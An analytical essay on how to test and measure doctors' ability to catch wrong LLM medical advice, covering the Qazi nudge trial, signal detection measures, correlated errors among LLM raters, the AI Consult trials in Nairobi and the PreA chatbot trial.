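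## Testing safeguards against wrong advice

A hospital that already uses an LLM needs to know how to help its doctors catch the model's mistakes. Researchers can test a safeguard, such as a warning display, by giving two groups of doctors the same advice, including planted errors, and adding the safeguard for only one group. Any difference in scores beyond chance is then due to the safeguard.

A trial of a warning estimates a different effect from the Qazi error trial. If doctors score 60% on cases with flawed advice without a warning and 68% with one, the warning raises scores by 8 percentage points. The trial can't show how much the flawed advice lowered scores, because every doctor received it. Both groups also need some sound advice, to detect whether the warning only makes doctors reject everything.

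### Explanations in an early trial

Before LLMs gave medical advice, a popular proposal was to show clinicians how an AI system had reached its prediction, so that they could notice if it had relied on the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist.

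Each clinician read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden failure of the lungs. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two vignettes had no AI input and provided a baseline (HealthDay, 2023). For six others, Jabbour and colleagues supplied AI predictions, some of them from a systematically biased model, meaning one that errs in a consistent direction, for example by rating pneumonia likely whenever a patient is old. The explanations for the predictions were images showing what had influenced them.

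Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline of clinicians working without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not reduce the harm. Since the baseline involved no AI, the 11.3-point drop doesn't include the lost benefit of good predictions. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of a good prediction and its explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

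An image of what influenced a prediction helps only clinicians who can tell when the model relied on the wrong information, and it may make the prediction more convincing to everyone else. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of LLM second opinions, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

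### The Qazi nudge trial

Qazi and colleagues tried rating the advice instead of explaining it. Their safeguard was a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented to steer people without removing any options. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the results for 72 doctors who had trained in using AI.

Each doctor had about 75 minutes to work through six vignettes adapted from real cases, under supervision. The researchers prepared ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations in advance and planted clinically significant errors in three of them. Doctors in both groups could open the same recommendations on a web page or ignore them. In the nudge group, opening the recommendations also brought up two cues.

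One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three LLMs each stated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The trial's registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. They come from three different developers, but GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so only two of the three ratings came from other models.

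The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95, 95 and 65 would average 85, so one LLM's low rating would turn the light red. Ratings of 100, 100 and 95 would turn it orange, so orange could cover anything from mild doubt to near certainty.

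Blinded graders scored the nudge group 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). This is reasonable evidence that the display helped on these six cases, although the true benefit could be very small.

The nudge group always saw both cues, so the trial can't separate their effects. The accuracy figure might even have done harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias, but a figure of 90% would have been far too high for the advice in this trial, half of which was wrong. To separate the effects, researchers could randomise doctors to see neither cue, the accuracy figure alone, the traffic light alone, or both.

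Another useful control group would see traffic lights shuffled at random among the cases. If shuffled lights raised scores as much as real ones, the benefit would come from reminding doctors to think, and the three LLMs' ratings would be unnecessary.

### What the researchers registered

The researchers registered a planned enrolment of 50 doctors. That was still the target in March 2026, when they last updated the entry that Syfrah reproduces. They expected to finish collecting data on 1 July, but the preprint appeared on 2 June and included 72 doctors.

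The number of doctors may have increased from 50 to 72 simply because more volunteered. The increase would matter if the researchers had tested the results at 50 doctors and kept recruiting because they weren't yet significant. Testing at 50 and again at 72 raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to between 7 and 8%. Nothing in the registration or the abstract suggests that this happened, and a P value of 0.016 would still be below the stricter threshold of about 0.03 that two tests require.

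The reported outcome is a percentage score for each case, the kind of score the researchers registered. The registration again gives 18 points for the most accurate first-choice diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable one, so a difference in this score largely reflects how often doctors chose the right disease.

The headline result differs from the plan in a more important way. The registered primary objective was to test whether the nudge improves scores on vignettes with deliberately flawed recommendations. The researchers also planned to compare its effect under different colours of light. The abstract reports a single difference, without separate results for flawed and sound cases.

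A gain of about 7.6 points could mean that doctors did 15 points better on flawed cases and no differently on sound ones. They could also have done 25 points better on flawed cases and 10 points worse on sound ones, if the display made them doubt good advice. Or they could have gained nothing on flawed cases and 15 points on sound ones, if a reassuring light led them to follow good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The nudge would then be useful, but it would not have reduced automation bias.

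The researchers stated in the registration that they would not share individual participants' data, but in the preprint they promise to release de-identified data publicly when a journal publishes the article. Anyone could then analyse the two kinds of case separately.

### Catching errors or rejecting more advice

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report a problem. It assumes that each recommendation arouses some doubt in the doctor. Wrong advice arouses more doubt on average, but some correct advice arouses more doubt than some wrong advice. The doctor rejects any recommendation that raises her doubt above a threshold.

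A safeguard can help her tell wrong advice from right, or it can just lower her threshold. To distinguish these, researchers need two rates: the share of wrong advice that doctors reject and the share of right advice that they reject. They combine them in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 60% gives 0.25, 40% gives −0.25 and 10% gives −1.28. If doctors reject wrong and right advice equally often, d′ is 0, because they can't tell the two apart.

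Suppose that without a safeguard, doctors reject 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. Their d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.0. The table compares three invented safeguards. Its last two columns give the share of all advice that doctors handle correctly, either by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice.

| Safeguard | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | Handled correctly, half the advice wrong | Handled correctly, 5% of the advice wrong |
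|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 65% | 87.5% |
| Targeted warning | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 75% | 88.5% |
| Blanket warning | 60% | 30% | 0.8 | 65% | 69.5% |
| Oversensitive alarm | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | 75% | 70.5% |

The targeted warning and the blanket warning both raise the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, but only the targeted warning makes doctors better at telling wrong advice from right. A trial that scored only flawed cases would not show this difference. The blanket warning does worse than lowering the threshold for rejecting advice. If doctors kept a d′ of 1.0 and rejected 60% of wrong advice, they would reject about 22% of right advice, compared with 30% under the blanket warning.

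Pooling flawed and sound cases shows that the blanket warning brings no overall gain when half the advice is wrong. But pooling can't distinguish the targeted warning from the oversensitive alarm, since both raise correct handling from 65% to 75%. At an error rate of 5%, the two are very different. In 1,000 recommendations, the oversensitive alarm would catch 20 more errors than no safeguard but lead doctors to reject 190 more pieces of good advice. That might be worth it if each rejection leads to a phone call and each missed error leads to a death, but to decide, a hospital would need to know how often doctors catch errors and how often they reject good advice.

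The results of the Qazi nudge trial could fit any of these patterns except the one for the blanket warning. To calculate d′, graders would also have to record whether the doctor had accepted the recommendation in each answer.

Researchers can't sensibly calculate d′ for each doctor from three flawed and three sound cases, because a doctor who catches all three errors has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. They would have to fit a single statistical model to all the doctors' results and estimate how much the safeguard changes the gap between the two rates. Estimating this change takes more doctors than estimating the pooled effect, which is one reason to plan the analysis before choosing the sample size.

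### A cue that made advice harder to resist

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers, first unaided and then with an LLM's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether each cited source supported the LLM's answer.

When physicians disagreed with the LLM and the LLM was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if no source seemed to support it and 77% of the time if one did. When the LLM was wrong, they resisted its answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support it and 35% of the time if one did.

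Physicians were therefore much more willing to accept both right and wrong answers when they saw a supporting citation. They also seem to have been worse at telling the two apart, since these rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 without support and 0.4 with it. This comparison is rough, because the citations weren't randomised and the physicians judged whether a source gave support. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. Even so, hospitals shouldn't assume that adding sources to an LLM's answers protects against its errors. A green traffic light beside wrong advice could also make physicians more willing to accept it.

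### When the checking models make the same mistake

How often a green or orange light appears beside wrong advice depends on how well the rating LLMs spot errors. Errors that researchers plant may be easier to spot. Suppose GPT-5.1 correctly diagnoses the man with the torn aorta and a researcher changes the diagnosis to a heart attack. GPT-5.1 would probably still favour a torn aorta when rating the altered advice, and the other two models might too. But if GPT-5.1 makes the mistake itself, something about the case has misled it and may mislead the other models too.

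LLMs share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct.

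More recent models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The formula for clustered answers applies here too:

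3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

On this measure, the three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models that made different errors gave more independent evidence, but on these pairs the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than the three strong models' vote (91.5% against 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues could not determine why strong models share errors.

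Neither study involved medical advice or the confidence ratings that set the traffic light, so the size of the problem in the Qazi nudge trial is unknown. In an invented example, doctors reject 40% of wrong advice without a red light and 65% with one. If the light turns red for 80% of planted errors, doctors catch 60% of all planted errors, a gain of 20 percentage points. If it turns red for only 30% of natural errors, they catch 47.5% of all natural errors, a gain of only 7.5 points. The gain would be smaller still if a green light made doctors less suspicious of a natural error than no light would.

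The bias could also go in the opposite direction. Lopez and colleagues showed that LLMs can adopt a clinician's mistaken ideas, so a well-written planted error might fool the rating models too. Researchers can test this without recruiting doctors by collecting natural errors from the advising model, planting errors in its correct answers to other cases of similar difficulty, and comparing how often each kind turns the light red. The rate of red lights on sound advice would show how many false alarms to expect.

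### Whether training helps

Every doctor in the Qazi nudge trial had completed at least 10 hours of training in using LLMs, including practice in evaluating their output. The trial therefore can't show whether the training helped, or whether the nudge would work for untrained doctors. They might benefit more from a warning because they have more to learn from it, or less because they don't understand what an average of three confidence ratings means.

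Participants in the Qazi error trial had taken a 20-hour course, as NEJM Clinician notes, but flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points overall. The course therefore did not make them immune. It may have reduced the loss, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. Hayden and colleagues' study of medical students had no such group either, since every student heard the lecture on AI's limits.

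Comparing trained doctors in one trial with untrained doctors in another, as with the Pakistani and American trials of LLM access, can't establish that AI-literacy training increases the benefits of LLM support. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation study, cites recent work as suggesting that these benefits may be stronger when doctors also have such training.

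To measure how training affects oversight, researchers would have to randomise which doctors receive it. They could give half the doctors the AI course and the other half an equally long course on something else, then give everyone the same mix of sound and flawed advice. The second group could take the AI course afterwards. As with a warning display, the researchers would need separate results for sound and flawed advice, because a course that dwells on LLMs' mistakes could make doctors reject more of both.

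Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose researchers randomised both the training and the type of advice to test whether training halves the 14-point loss in the Qazi error trial. They would be looking for a 7-point difference between the loss with training and the loss without it, each of which has its own random error. To match the original trial's power to detect 14 points, they would need 16 times as many doctors, or about 700. Giving every doctor both sound and flawed advice would reduce that number.

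## From vignette results to clinical practice

A hospital can reliably use the Qazi error trial to predict how its own doctors would cope with wrong AI advice only if its doctors, cases and AI resemble those in the trial. The doctors need similar skill and experience with AI, and the cases need to be about as hard. The AI has to make similar mistakes about as often and give its advice at a similar point in the doctors' work.

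A difference between the trial and the hospital matters only if it changes how much the advice alters doctors' decisions. If the hospital's doctors would score 10 percentage points lower than the trial's doctors whether the advice was sound or flawed, flawed advice would lower scores by the same amount in both places.

Researchers can also correct for a difference if they know how the effect varies with it. If flawed advice lowers scores by 30 points for junior doctors and 10 points for senior doctors, the average drop should be 14 points in a hospital where 80% of the doctors are senior. But researchers can't correct for conditions that nobody in the trial experienced, such as a queue of other patients.

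The AI's error rate in clinical practice will almost certainly differ from the rate in the trial. Qazi and colleagues put errors in the AI advice for half of the flawed-advice group's cases, and no hospital would knowingly keep a system that was wrong that often.

### Adjusting for the error rate

Suppose that, compared with no advice, right advice adds 10 points to doctors' scores and wrong advice costs them 20. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong,

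net effect = (1 − *e*) × 10 − *e* × 20 = 10 − 30*e*

| Share of advice that is wrong | Net effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −5 points |
| One third | 0 |
| 5% | +8.5 points |

The doctors respond to each kind of advice the same way in all three rows, but the AI is harmful in the first row and beneficial in the last.

The calculation assumes that every wrong recommendation causes a loss of 20 points. The loss may be larger when errors are rare, because clinicians may then check less. If it doubled to 40 points at an error rate of 5%, the net effect would fall from 8.5 to 7.5 points. Even a loss of 100 points per error, the largest possible, would leave a net gain of 4.5 points.

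The objection is stronger when right advice adds little. If right advice raises scores by 2 points, about what Goh and colleagues found for diagnosis, and wrong advice lowers them by 20, the net effect at a 5% error rate is +0.9 points. If the loss from wrong advice doubles, the net effect is −0.1. However, greater trust could also make right advice more useful, because doctors would accept more of it.

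An average score can also hide a serious error behind many small improvements. A hospital might reasonably refuse a system that slightly improved hundreds of routine treatment plans but caused one more doctor to miss a torn aorta.

Researchers could measure how the harm from an AI error changes with the error rate by randomising doctors to a series of cases with many AI errors or few, then giving everyone the same planted error in the last case. Neither Qazi trial varied the error rate this way.

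Wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy in Dratsch and colleagues' breast-screening experiment, but AI support improved results in practice. Sánchez also describes MASAI, a trial that randomised about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would have revealed missed cases, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

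The two results are compatible if the Swedish system was right much more often than the suggestions in the experiment. MASAI shows that the AI's benefits outweighed any mistakes the radiologists let through, but it doesn't show that the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Studies in working clinics measure the net effect of AI advice at the AI's actual error rate. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a social enterprise in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice, provide most of the care at these clinics.

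The clinics' software, AI Consult, checks the clinician's work, whereas in oversight trials the clinician usually checks the AI's. GPT-4o reviews the notes she writes each time she moves on from a field such as diagnosis or medication. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up flags a serious concern that she must acknowledge before continuing. She still makes the decision, so she has to judge whether the AI's objection is right.

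Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to use AI Consult. After some departures, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. For the second group, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them.

A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 6.9 to 24.2) and 13% fewer treatment errors (interval 6.8 to 18.3) than those without it. In absolute terms, the published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

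The benefit took time to appear. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved few more problems than those who couldn't. The software was often slow, and some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

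Penda sped up the software, coached the clinicians and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

This target has a drawback for human oversight, because a clinician can improve her rate by following every red alert, right or wrong, and worsens it by rejecting a wrong one. Penda's reviewers found the red alerts generally good, so the pressure to follow them probably helped patients. But we can't tell from the rate whether clinicians became better at judging the alerts or just more willing to follow them.

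The error rates are also uncertain because the physicians often disagreed. Two of them independently rated each of 1,387 visits. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether a visit contained an error (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests and other investigations.

Random rating mistakes make the difference between two error rates look smaller than it is. Suppose 40% of visits in one group and 30% in the other contain an error, and raters catch 70% of these but wrongly report an error in 20% of the visits without one. They will record rates of 40% and 35%, so a true difference of 10 percentage points will look like 5.

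The true benefit of AI Consult may therefore be larger than the study found. It may also be smaller, because clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the raters, who saw only the notes, may have mistaken better record-keeping for better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

A later trial in Penda's clinics measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

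Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult (interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The adjusted result favours AI Consult although the unadjusted percentages don't, probably because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics have more treatment failures whatever the clinician does, the unadjusted percentages are misleading.

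Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily miss a modest benefit. Their best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that clinicians' notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the result for treatment plans was similar. These improvements may have little effect on recovery within two weeks, since many common infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

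Vignette results could have led a clinic manager to expect more. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, cites research in Rwanda in which LLMs scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. That research compared models with clinicians, whereas Penda's patients saw clinicians who could ignore the model's advice.

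Clinicians often ignored the AI's advice, at least in part. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Even if every outright refusal was among them, at least 484 came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Most of these clinicians had probably left out part of a good recommendation. Under-reliance therefore seems to have been the more common problem, and a trial that scores only responses to flawed advice would not have detected it.

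### Harmful advice in real consultations

An audit of an earlier version of AI Consult provides more direct evidence about wrong advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covered July to September 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get GPT-4o's comments. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records, including the clinician's initial notes, the AI's response and the final notes.

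They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, 37 of which raised major safety concerns. Clinicians appeared to have adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so at least part of it reached the final notes in 58% of the 115 cases. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm.

In the other 48 cases the clinicians did not act on the advice, but they may not have noticed the danger. They made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all the consultations, but left the harmful advice unused in only 42% of cases. If they had been good at spotting harmful advice, we would expect them to ignore it more often than advice in general.

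This comparison is rough. Many of the harmful recommendations concerned drugs, and clinicians may act on those more readily than on a suggestion to ask another question. Some clinicians may also have already planned the same treatment, in which case the AI did not mislead them.

*From model failure to system harm* uses the audit and the later trial to argue that researchers should separately measure harmful AI output, clinicians' use of it and patients' outcomes. A rough calculation supports this. Harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 of 1,469 consultations (4.6%). At the same rate, it would have influenced the care of about 214 patients in the trial's AI group.

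If treatment failed as a result for one in 20 of those patients, the trial would have had about 11 extra failures. A count of around 100 failures can easily vary by 20 through chance, so nobody would have noticed the extra ones. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and the software had changed by the time of the trial. Even so, a reassuring result for patients overall can't show that clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

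### Notes from the PreA trial

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors had adopted an AI's text. Their chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients on a phone before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial randomised patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, with help from staff, or not at all. The analysis included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

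The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Their consultations with patients who had used PreA alone lasted 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who hadn't used it.

Tao and colleagues tested for copying by training a computer program to distinguish notes about patients who had used PreA from notes about those who hadn't. They kept a third of the 876 notes for the test. The program got an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Tossing a coin would give roughly the same score, because about two thirds of the notes were about PreA users. Separate comparisons of the history, examination, diagnoses, tests and treatments also found no significant differences.

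Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content". It is decent evidence that the specialists did not paste PreA's text into their notes, but they had little chance to, because the researchers showed the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying.

The test could easily miss a doctor who accepted PreA's diagnosis and wrote it in her own words, because a diagnosis of gastritis reads the same whether it came from PreA or from the doctor. Wrong advice would be even harder to detect this way. If PreA had been wrong in 5% of cases and the specialists had accepted every mistake, only about 29 of the 576 notes about PreA users would have contained an error, and each might have looked ordinary.

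The doctors' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of cases. They disagreed in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the doctor had left the diagnosis blank. We would expect high agreement if PreA was usually right, but also if the doctors deferred to it. Most of the specialists found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 doctors particularly valued its diagnostic suggestions, so PreA probably had some influence.

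A better test would have all the patients talk to PreA but show the report to only half of the doctors. If the diagnoses matched PreA's in 90% of cases when doctors saw the report and 75% when they didn't, the difference would show how much the report influenced them. Experts could then check whether it had moved the doctors towards right diagnoses or wrong ones.

### Studying errors without planting them

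Planting an error in a real patient's care would endanger the patient without benefiting them. Consent would not make this acceptable, because the patient would be agreeing to let researchers mislead the doctor about a real illness. A second doctor could review every decision before it took effect, but might also miss the error.

Hidden advice of the kind Penda recorded in shadow mode offers a way round this. Researchers would collect AI advice for every patient and randomise which clinicians see it. Experts who don't know whether a clinician saw the advice would then identify the cases in which it was wrong. The added effect of the wrong advice is

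(share making the AI's mistake when they see the advice) − (share making the same mistake when they don't)

If 50% of clinicians who see the AI's incorrect advice make the same mistake, compared with 20% of clinicians working unaided, seeing the advice adds 30 percentage points to the error rate. The unaided group accounts for clinicians who would have made the mistake anyway. The AI's errors in this comparison are natural rather than planted.

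The method works best if the AI gives its advice before the clinician has written much. AI Consult responds to the clinician's notes, and during the study, clinicians who used it learned to avoid some of the problems that triggered red alerts. The cases with wrong advice could therefore differ between the two groups.

Hiding advice raises its own ethical problem, because some of it would have helped. Korom and colleagues report that a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. They judged that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. Researchers who hide advice need to decide beforehand whether anyone will monitor it and when that person must step in.

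Auditing natural errors is simpler because researchers can use existing records. But they still need to know what the right decision was, and notes written by the clinician they are judging are an imperfect guide to that.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger check at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinics then examined and treated the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing whether the LLM had helped. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided further evidence.

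The same design could measure how often naturally occurring bad advice makes a plan worse. It records each health worker's decision before and after the advice, and the physician can correct a harmful plan before it affects the patient. The design needs a physician for every patient, so it suits a study of a few clinics better than routine monitoring.

Researchers can still plant errors at a real clinic if the patient is an actor. The actor could arrive during an ordinary shift, and the clinic's usual software could display wrong advice the researchers had prepared. The clinicians would have agreed months earlier to a few such visits, without knowing the dates. They would face the normal queue, interruptions and slow computers, which are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

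The researchers would have to make sure that nobody dispensed the drugs or performed risky tests on the actor. Each visit would also take an appointment from a real patient, which would limit how many visits they could justify. Adding an invented record to the notes a clinician reviews would take less time, but it would suit only tasks that don't require seeing the patient.

### When the model changes

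GPT-4o supplied the advice in the Qazi error trial and in Penda's clinics, and ChatGPT-5.1 supplied it in the Qazi nudge trial. Newer models have superseded both. By the time Korom and colleagues wrote up their results, OpenAI had already released models that they considered stronger than the one they had tested. Agweyu and colleagues, who finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and published in June 2026, describe their results as a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

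The 7.8% rate of harmful advice applied to one model with one set of instructions, and a software update could quickly change it. Doctors' responses to a particular wrong recommendation depend more on the doctors than on the model, so they may change more slowly. If a false diagnosis of heart attack misleads 40% of doctors today, it may mislead a similar share in two years, whichever model makes it. But that share could also change as doctors use better systems and come to trust them more.

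Newer models may also make mistakes that are harder to notice, because developers can most easily find and fix blatant errors. The remaining errors may also come with more convincing reasons. Suppose an old model is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors catch 60% of its errors, so they miss wrong advice in 4% of cases. If a new model is wrong in only 4% of cases but doctors catch 20% of its errors, they still miss wrong advice in 3.2% of cases.

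The new model makes 60% fewer errors, but the number that doctors accept falls by only 20%. Patients are safer than before. However, a hospital that assumed its doctors would still catch 60% of the errors would underestimate the number that get through by half.

It is not yet known whether the remaining errors are harder to notice. Researchers could test this by showing doctors natural errors from old and new models without saying which model made them. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the de-identified notes and AI responses from the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed in the trial. Other researchers could run newer models on the same notes, see which mistakes persist, and build vignettes around those.

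### The case for vignettes

Vignette trials are fast, which is a considerable advantage when models change so quickly. Qazi and colleagues collected the data for their error trial in eight weeks with 44 doctors. Other researchers could repeat such a trial for each major model, replacing only the advice.

Vignette trials can also measure directly what clinicians do when the AI is wrong, without putting patients at risk. This evidence is harder to get from live trials. The Penda trial followed more than 9,000 patients, but its main result does not show what clinicians did when the AI was wrong.

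Vignettes leave out many of the reasons why oversight succeeds or fails at work. A vignette trial would not have shown that Penda's alerts arrived too late, or that clinicians would respond to them after being coached and compared with their colleagues. The size of an effect in a vignette trial is therefore weak evidence of its size in a clinic.

Comparisons between safeguards probably transfer better to practice. If one warning display helps doctors catch many more planted errors than another, without making them reject correct advice more often, a hospital has good reason to try that display first. The ranking could still change in practice, for example if the better display takes 30 seconds to read. The hospital can check this by randomising clinicians to one display or the other in a live trial, which needs no planted errors because the AI will make real ones.
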